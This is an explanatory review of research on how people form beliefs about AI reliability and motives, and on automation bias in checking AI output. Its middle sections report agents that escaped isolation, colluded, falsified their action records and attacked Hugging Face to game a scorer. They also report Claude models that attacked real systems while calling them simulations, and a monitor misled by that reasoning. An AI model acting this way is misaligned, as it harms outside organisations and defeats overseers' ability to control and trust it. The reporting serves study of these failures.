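People often use the same AI for unrelated tasks, and their impression of it from one task can affect what they expect of it on the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round, they either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

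People carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task expected about 3 points more at the start of the next. Some people may give high numbers throughout, which would produce the same pattern. But the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted expectations for the next one when the analysis left out people's stated beliefs. Since task order was randomly assigned, this suggests that experience did carry over.

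Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next. That was true of their scripted AI, but participants could not know it. A system that is bad at grammar may well be bad at other things, so carrying over part of an impression can make sense. But it also makes people miss differences in the AI's ability between tasks. A person who starts the picture questions after the grammar task will underestimate the AI at first.

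Ten rounds did little to correct this, because people revised their beliefs at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this view as firmly as if they had seen ten results. After one more success, Bayes' rule would raise their estimate to about 64%, but a typical participant would have moved to about 62%. Learning is probably even slower outside the experiment, where users seldom see the correct answer after every attempt.

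People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. Before they had seen any results, their estimates of the AI's accuracy were about 8 percentage points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation.

### What a model knows and what people think it knows

People can judge an AI by its record or judge a single answer by how it reads, but a language model's good and bad answers may sound equally confident. The probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers often give a fair indication of whether the answer it picks is right, but users normally see only the text.

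*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers, taken from its internal probabilities, with people's confidence in those answers. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In an illustration of the method, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while a reader who sees the explanation estimates 95%.

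To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was right. If people's average confidence in a group of answers is 90% but 60% of the answers are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. The overall error is the average across groups, weighted by group size. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

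| Model and type of question | Model's own error | People's error, usual explanations | People's error, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |

With the usual explanations, the gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and about 14 for PaLM 2, an older Google model. On these multiple-choice questions, people mostly expected too much of the models. The gap for GPT-4o mini was only 2.4 points, but this understates the problem because the model tended to be underconfident, while much of people's error was overconfidence.

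People also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which makes people look more overconfident in the models than they would be in ordinary use. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have expected too much of it in the experiment. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

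Changing the wording helped in a second experiment. Each explanation began with a statement of whether the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at recognising right answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may partly explain overconfident explanations, since evaluators tend to prefer detailed answers.

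The last column of the table comes from a simulation based on this second experiment. Participants saw sure and unsure wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording matched that confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points instead of 15.0, still below 26.4.

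Better calibration did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they were right about as often as the model was, even when the wording matched the model's confidence. The matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but most did not know enough to find better ones. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

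These models are old, and people have had more practice with AI since. The newer experiments do not show whether people's predictions have improved. Biswas et al. and Anthis et al. controlled the AI's errors, so their results describe how people learn rather than how well people know current systems. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested predictions about GPT-4, also an older model. Explanations raised the 28 participants' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

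Users could also ask an AI whether it can do a task, but the reply may be too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. The study switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. A user who lets the model try first may get a better estimate, but only after delegating the task.

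## Beliefs about what an AI wants and will do

A user can test whether an AI can solve an equation by giving it one and checking the answer, but an AI's motives are harder to check. Suppose a shop's AI assistant might be trying either to help customers or to sell as much as possible. When the most suitable product is also the most expensive, both goals lead to the same recommendation, so a hundred such recommendations are no evidence of which goal the assistant has. A customer would need to find a case where the two goals conflict.

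A single success can sometimes prove that an AI has an ability, but it takes more evidence to establish a disposition, meaning what the AI tends to do when it could do several things. Situations that would reveal a disposition may be rare in ordinary use, and some are too dangerous to stage for real, such as giving an AI the chance to attack another company. An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Asking it about its motives isn't conclusive, because those motives can shape the answer.

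### One chatbot, three descriptions

People who lack such evidence may believe what others tell them. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing, and the third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. All three groups used the same two chatbots. Half of each group talked to one based on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

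Of the people who were told the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the malicious one. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice higher. The descriptions had more effect on people who talked to the GPT-3 chatbot.

The beliefs also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, it replied more positively, and the effect grew as they went on. For people who expected malice, the conversations grew more negative. A user who talks to a chatbot to find out what it is like may therefore produce some of the evidence that seems to confirm their first impression. The percentages may not hold today, because the chatbots are long out of date and people now have more experience of their own to compare with a description.

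### Predicting a chatbot's character

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested how well people could predict the character of a chatbot whose instructions they had written. Eighty participants wrote system prompts for a chatbot that gives emotional support. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The participants then predicted the chatbot's character on eight scales, such as sycophantic to honest. The analysis treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits and left out "toxic", which none of the prompts activated.

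The predictions differed significantly from the measured values for 11 of the remaining 15 traits. People expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and truthful, and less sycophantic, than the measurements indicated. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, though people made their largest error on a neutral trait, greatly underestimating how serious the chatbot would be. They also slightly underestimated how respectful it would be. The 11 errors are not independent, because the researchers counted an error at both ends of three scales.

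The measurements came from the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. To measure empathy, the researchers had one AI write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, responded to each situation under each prompt, and a third AI rated the responses. The researchers kept the responses that matched their prompts, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The result is a persona vector, a direction in activation space that separates empathetic responses from unempathetic ones.

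A participant's system prompt gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction. If **a** stands for the activations at the end of the prompt and **b** for the persona vector, the score is

*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. If **b** is (3, 4), its length is 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2, which counts as empathetic, and a prompt with activations (−2, −1) scores −2. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the most extreme prompts they could generate scored 1 or −1.

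These scores are a doubtful measure of behaviour because they describe the model before the conversation begins. To validate them, Karny and colleagues generated prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight scales, but only 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making things up). This shows that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, but a chatbot prompted to be honest may still flatter a user who pushes for praise. Rating the participants' recorded conversations for the same traits would have been a more direct check.

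The comparison also assumes that the two scales match. If someone predicts 8 out of 10 for empathy, it isn't clear what fraction of the most extreme prompt's score that should equal. Shorter prompts also scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning. Some of the apparent optimism could come from these choices. People's predictions also rose and fell with the scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, and this result is firmer.

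Before chatting, 42 of the participants saw their scores in a circular chart. They rated the chart very helpful, at about 6 out of 7, but it made no significant difference to how often they revised their prompts or to their final chatbots' scores. It didn't make them more confident in predicting unintended behaviour either. Nobody repeated the trait predictions after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether it improved their accuracy.

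People who saw the chart did report more trust in their chatbot than those who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, *p* = 0.042). But this difference was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and their trust had not grown significantly more during the session than the other participants' had. If the effect is real, the chart made people trust their chatbots more without helping them design better ones. The chart may still have been useful to some. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

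### What users expect of assistants and agents

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of an ingredient and plan a day out. The participants had conflicting ideas about how Copilot would respond. Some wrote long prompts because they expected more detail in return, while others kept prompts short because they thought it would miss details in long ones. Some addressed it as they would a person. They had learned these strategies from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from Microsoft.

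When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own wording. They may sometimes have been right, but this habit makes a false belief about the AI hard to correct, because they then see every failure as evidence about the prompt. Many also thought the same question would get the same answer later if Copilot's sources had not changed, but language models usually generate text partly at random, so the answer can change even when the sources don't.

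With agents, users also have to predict what the system will do without them. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed the marketing of 102 agent products, then had 31 people do simple tasks with two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants mostly succeeded at the tasks and were generally impressed. But the agents' abilities did not match what participants expected, and the agents acted as if users already trusted them. The agents also didn't adapt to different ways of working together, communicated too much and were poor at recognizing their own limits.

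Several of these problems concern how an agent tends to behave, such as whether it will ask before acting or admit that a task is beyond its abilities. A user can't learn this from a list of the agent's features. Both studies were small and used simple tasks, so they are better evidence of which misunderstandings occur than of how common they are.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

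Developers can read an AI's reasoning and run the AI thousands of times, but they misjudge it too. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a practice program by using one particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that some 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know this was happening.

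Some of the errors were about the test. The isolation did not work, and many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its practice programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI could have corrected either error without learning anything about the agents.

Those errors do not explain why the agents attacked an outside company. The agents had been instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In the transcripts METR checked, agents often recognised that they were acting outside the task, but few held back for that reason. Anyone who had relied on the instructions to keep them on task was wrong about the agents themselves. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so its findings don't establish what OpenAI's staff had expected.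 But the agents' behaviour surprised Ajeya Cotra, an outside expert and one of the investigators, who wrote about it on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Agents had already been leaving messages for one another in June, and in early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a security flaw and switched to a new system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July without having changed what the agents tended to do, and by the next day they were exchanging messages again.

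The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, largely to find information about the scorer. Even a developer who knew exactly what the agents wanted would not have predicted the attack without knowing what they believed about the test.

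METR inferred the agents' motives mainly from their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. An AI labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
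| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to inspect these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents involved were other copies of it. The investigators could not question the main model, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

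The agents' actions provide some independent evidence. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would produce information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. But some of them thought they had already lost because the scorer would detect that they had looked at an illegitimate answer, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The behaviour could reflect concern for other agents, a judgment that they had little left to lose, or a habit from training.

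### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic misjudged the models' motives in its first account of a similar set of incidents. In July 2026, it reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

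In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had been wrong about the set-up, which had an open connection, but it had also been wrong about the models because it had relied on what Claude said it believed.

To test that belief, the researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points, changed something in the model's input or reasoning, and counted how often the model continued.

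| Model | How it described its target | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Added signs that the internet was real | It carried on in about 45% of replays, as it did without the signs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | It never carried on with its original plan |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Inserted the thought that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of replays, compared with 14% after a neutral thought |
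| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Added proof that the company was real | It acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the proof |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Added a notice forbidding access | It acted against the target in 23% of replays, mostly just by reading data |

All three models attacked real systems, but different things would have stopped them. Opus 4.7 seemed to think it had permission. The research model seemed to care whether its target was real, though it was too ready to decide that the target wasn't. Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them, but it carried on about as often either way. Its stated belief that everything was simulated was therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour.

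Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When the researchers showed each piece to separate copies of the model without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 identified such signs in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

A single transcript can mislead readers about what a model will do. In one transcript, the research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that the model reliably avoids harming real companies.

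Anthropic concluded that the models were recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks, and found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they had done. This evidence is better than the July account's because it includes what the models did when researchers changed the situation. However, the replays began partway through an attack, which may have made the models more likely to continue, and other AI systems classified much of the output. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the models' activations, but treated the results as weak evidence because its tools can produce false descriptions. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and has asked METR to investigate independently.

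An AI monitor repeated the mistake in Anthropic's July account. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was at stake. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### When the AI knows it is a test

Developers try to learn a model's dispositions by testing it before release. If the model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test, the results may be a poor guide to its conduct in use. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model thinks the situation is artificial, *h*₁ the rate of harmful behaviour in those cases and *h*₂ the rate in all others. The overall rate is

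*ph*₁ + (1 − *p*)*h*₂.

Even if *h*₁ and *h*₂ stay the same, the overall rate of harm changes with *p*. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 5% of real tasks (invented numbers). If it does harm 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise, it will do harm in about 3% of test runs and 19% of real tasks. Tests can also overstate the harm. If the same model instead does harm 40% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time otherwise, the rates will be about 36% in tests and 4% in real tasks.

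Anthropic ran into the second problem when it tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. The model was right, and it might have refused to attack a real company.

But that reading is too reassuring, because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation. A model that harms only what it considers fake is safe only if it can tell fake from real. In the formula, such a model has a low *h*₂, but its *p* in real use might be much higher than developers assume. The replays raise another doubt, because *p* depends on what the model believes, and researchers can mostly observe only what it writes.

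A model that knows it is being tested does not necessarily behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested and tried to satisfy the scorer they imagined. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. Anthropic's simulation used an AI to play the people in the scenario, and messages that sound AI-written can reveal that the scenario is a test. A test can also miss a disposition because nobody thought of the situation that brings it out. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one to its pre-release tests, but does not know how often a model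 will face similar conditions in use.

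## Automation bias and overtrust

A user who cannot be sure what an AI will do can still check its work, or read a command before approving it. People often skip this check, or do it and miss the error. Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves.

In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as Grigorev did when he approved the command that deleted his database. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan.

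### From cockpits to clinics

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which crews of pilots were as prone to this bias as pilots flying alone.

Other researchers were studying complacency, in which operators monitor a machine too little because they assume it is working. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work alongside research on automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They proposed a single model of both problems, based on attention. On this account, a person can miss a machine's error without having any particular belief about how reliable it is.

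In medicine, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed a strict measure of commission errors. It counts "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes their own correct answer to a wrong one on the system's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies in various medical fields had found this in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely.

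### When a check is worth its cost

Not every skipped check is a mistake. If *p* is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output and *c* the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an uncaught AI error loses $100 and a check costs $2. The check is worth it if the AI is wrong more than 2% of the time. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% expects to lose only $1 per task by not checking, so they skip the check. If the true rate is 5%, they lose an average of $5 per task, or $500 over 100 tasks, when checking every task would have cost $200.

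A wrong belief about reliability is only one reason people accept an AI's errors. The table compares it with two others, using the same loss of 100 and a true error rate of 5%.

| Cause | Believed error rate | Cost of a check | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about reliability | 1% | 2 | The person decides not to check | Evidence of the true error rate |
| High cost of checking | 5% | 8 | The person decides not to check | A quicker way to check |
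| Lapsed attention | 5% | 2 | The person means to check but overlooks the error | Fewer competing tasks |

All three people accept the same wrong output, but only the one who believes the error rate is 1% has a false model of the AI. The person for whom a check takes 8 units of effort knows how often the AI fails and has sensibly decided not to check. The inattentive person also knows, but doesn't act on it. An experimenter can't separate these cases just by counting accepted errors, and would also have to ask people how often they think the AI is wrong and vary how much effort a check takes.

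The rule assumes that a check finds every error. If the check finds only a share *d* of them, the benefit shrinks to *p* × *d* × *L*. It also leaves out that people respond to their own potential loss, which may be much smaller than the loss to a patient or an employer.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) is the best-known demonstration of overtrust. Robinette and colleagues had 26 people interact with a guide robot, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in.

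Some participants may have believed that an emergency robot must know something they didn't. But smoke also makes it risky to stop and look for another exit. Others may have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment, in which case following the robot was safe. The results show that people will follow a machine they have just seen fail, but not why.

### Effort, attitude and pay

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites in its discussion of automation bias, varied the effort directly. In it, 2,784 people in the United States checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had scripted them. The researchers randomly selected some participants to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error, and some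 to be offered a bonus for good performance.

Participants who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. Since the researchers assigned the extra work at random, this difference can't come from what people believed about the AI beforehand. It is consistent with the checking rule. If fixing an error takes effort *k*, finding it saves only *L* − *k*. With *L* = 100, an error rate of 5% and *k* = 70, a check is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is less than the effort of 2 it requires. A participant might even see an error and leave it without holding any false belief.

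The bonus had no consistent effect, although the rule implies that people should check more when the stakes are higher. Perhaps the bonus was too small to matter, or people weren't weighing the pros and cons of checking as the rule assumes.

Beck and colleagues found that participants' attitudes towards AI and automation, recorded in a separate survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else they measured, including age and other demographic characteristics. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts accepted more wrong suggestions. This fits the idea that people's beliefs about an AI's reliability determine how hard they look for errors. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

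### Doctors with wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 trained pathology experts on a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate displayed. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but it also produced negative consultations at a rate of about 7%, within the range found in the older medical studies. Time pressure did not make these more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart.

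The researchers also examined how far the experts moved towards the AI. A common measure is the weight of advice:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and gave it more weight under time pressure. They describe this as anchoring, a bias towards a number one has just seen. But they acknowledge that averaging two independent estimates that are about equally good is a sensible way to use advice. Whether a weight near one half is too high depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the expert.

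Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
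|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten good suggestions at the start gave the radiologists reason to think the system was more reliable than it was, so a false belief probably contributed to their errors. However, these figures compare wrong advice with right advice, and right advice may have raised scores above what the radiologists would have scored alone, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may include both the harm from bad suggestions and the loss of good ones.

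The same difficulty affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

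Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time among physicians who received flawed recommendations and 90.5% of the time among the others.

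Every physician in the trial received recommendations, so it can't show that bad advice is worse than none. All of them had also taken the course, so the trial can't rule out that the course helped but wasn't enough. The physicians were judging a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had made wrong half the time. A physician who knew how well the ordinary model performs would have expected better, and so would have checked too little.

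### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents turn checking into a series of small decisions. By default, Claude Code used to ask before each action that might have consequences. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of proposed plans. Many people had stopped receiving some or all of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

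A 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. To test how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used the results to justify making the checker the default in August 2026. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk.

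The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their attention may have faded, but they may also have come to believe that dangerous commands were less likely. If a tester starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous and then sees 50 safe ones, a standard formula puts the risk of the next one at 1/52, or about 1.9%. The formula adds one to the number of dangerous commands seen and divides by the total plus two. If letting a dangerous command through is 50 times as bad as having to check a command, checking is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%, so the tester's estimate is just low enough to justify stopping.

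The calculation is different for a developer with a real database. Reading a one-line command takes seconds, and losing the data could easily be 10,000 times worse than spending that time. Checking is then worthwhile even if only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and 50 safe commands are far too little evidence to justify stopping. But a glance that catches 13.6% of dangerous commands provides only 13.6% of the benefit, so a developer who relies on reading the requests has to read them carefully.

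Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review won't reveal that an agent has sent a password somewhere, because the action leaves no trace in the code.

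Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action more freely.

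These results make it hard to blame ignorance of the risks in general, though a developer may know that agents leak passwords and still believe that their own agent won't. The effort of supervision could be part of the explanation, since 63% of the developers rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. But the survey relied on self-reports, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research that found a gap between how developers said they would review AI-written code and how they actually reviewed it.

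### More experience, fewer checks

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub during 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

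In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' later requests were also no smaller than their early ones.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. Under the checking rule, however, those reviewers would inspect less, because fewer checks are worth the effort when the error rate falls. A reviewer who approves a change also has less to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. If the code did improve, the reviewers' beliefs may have become more accurate while their checking declined.

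Experienced users may also supervise differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code longer more often let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Part of the shift may just be users changing a default setting they had never liked. Watching and interrupting works well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but poorly when a single command can delete a database.

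### Too little trust

Under the checking rule, too much distrust is also wasteful. Someone who believes that an AI fails 5% of the time when the true rate is 1% will spend 2 on each check to avoid an average loss of 1, wasting 100 over 100 tasks. The person with the opposite error wasted 300, because they lost 500 when checks would have taken 200.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. In both groups, people switched to a wrong recommendation less than 10% of the time and rejected a correct one significantly more often. The experiment did not test errors of omission, where people might have been too trusting.

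Rejecting good advice from an algorithm is known as algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, even when researchers told people that the algorithm was more accurate than they were. It also reports that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

The bids in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues indicate roughly how much value people may leave unused. Each success paid 50 cents, so a tool that failed 10% of the time was worth 45 cents, but people who had seen that failure rate bid an average of 27 cents. At a failure rate of 50%, the tool was worth 25 cents and the average bid was 21 cents. People therefore undervalued the more reliable tool by 18 cents and the less reliable one by only 4. Some of the shortfall may come from dislike of risk, or from people's doubts about their ability to write the prompts.

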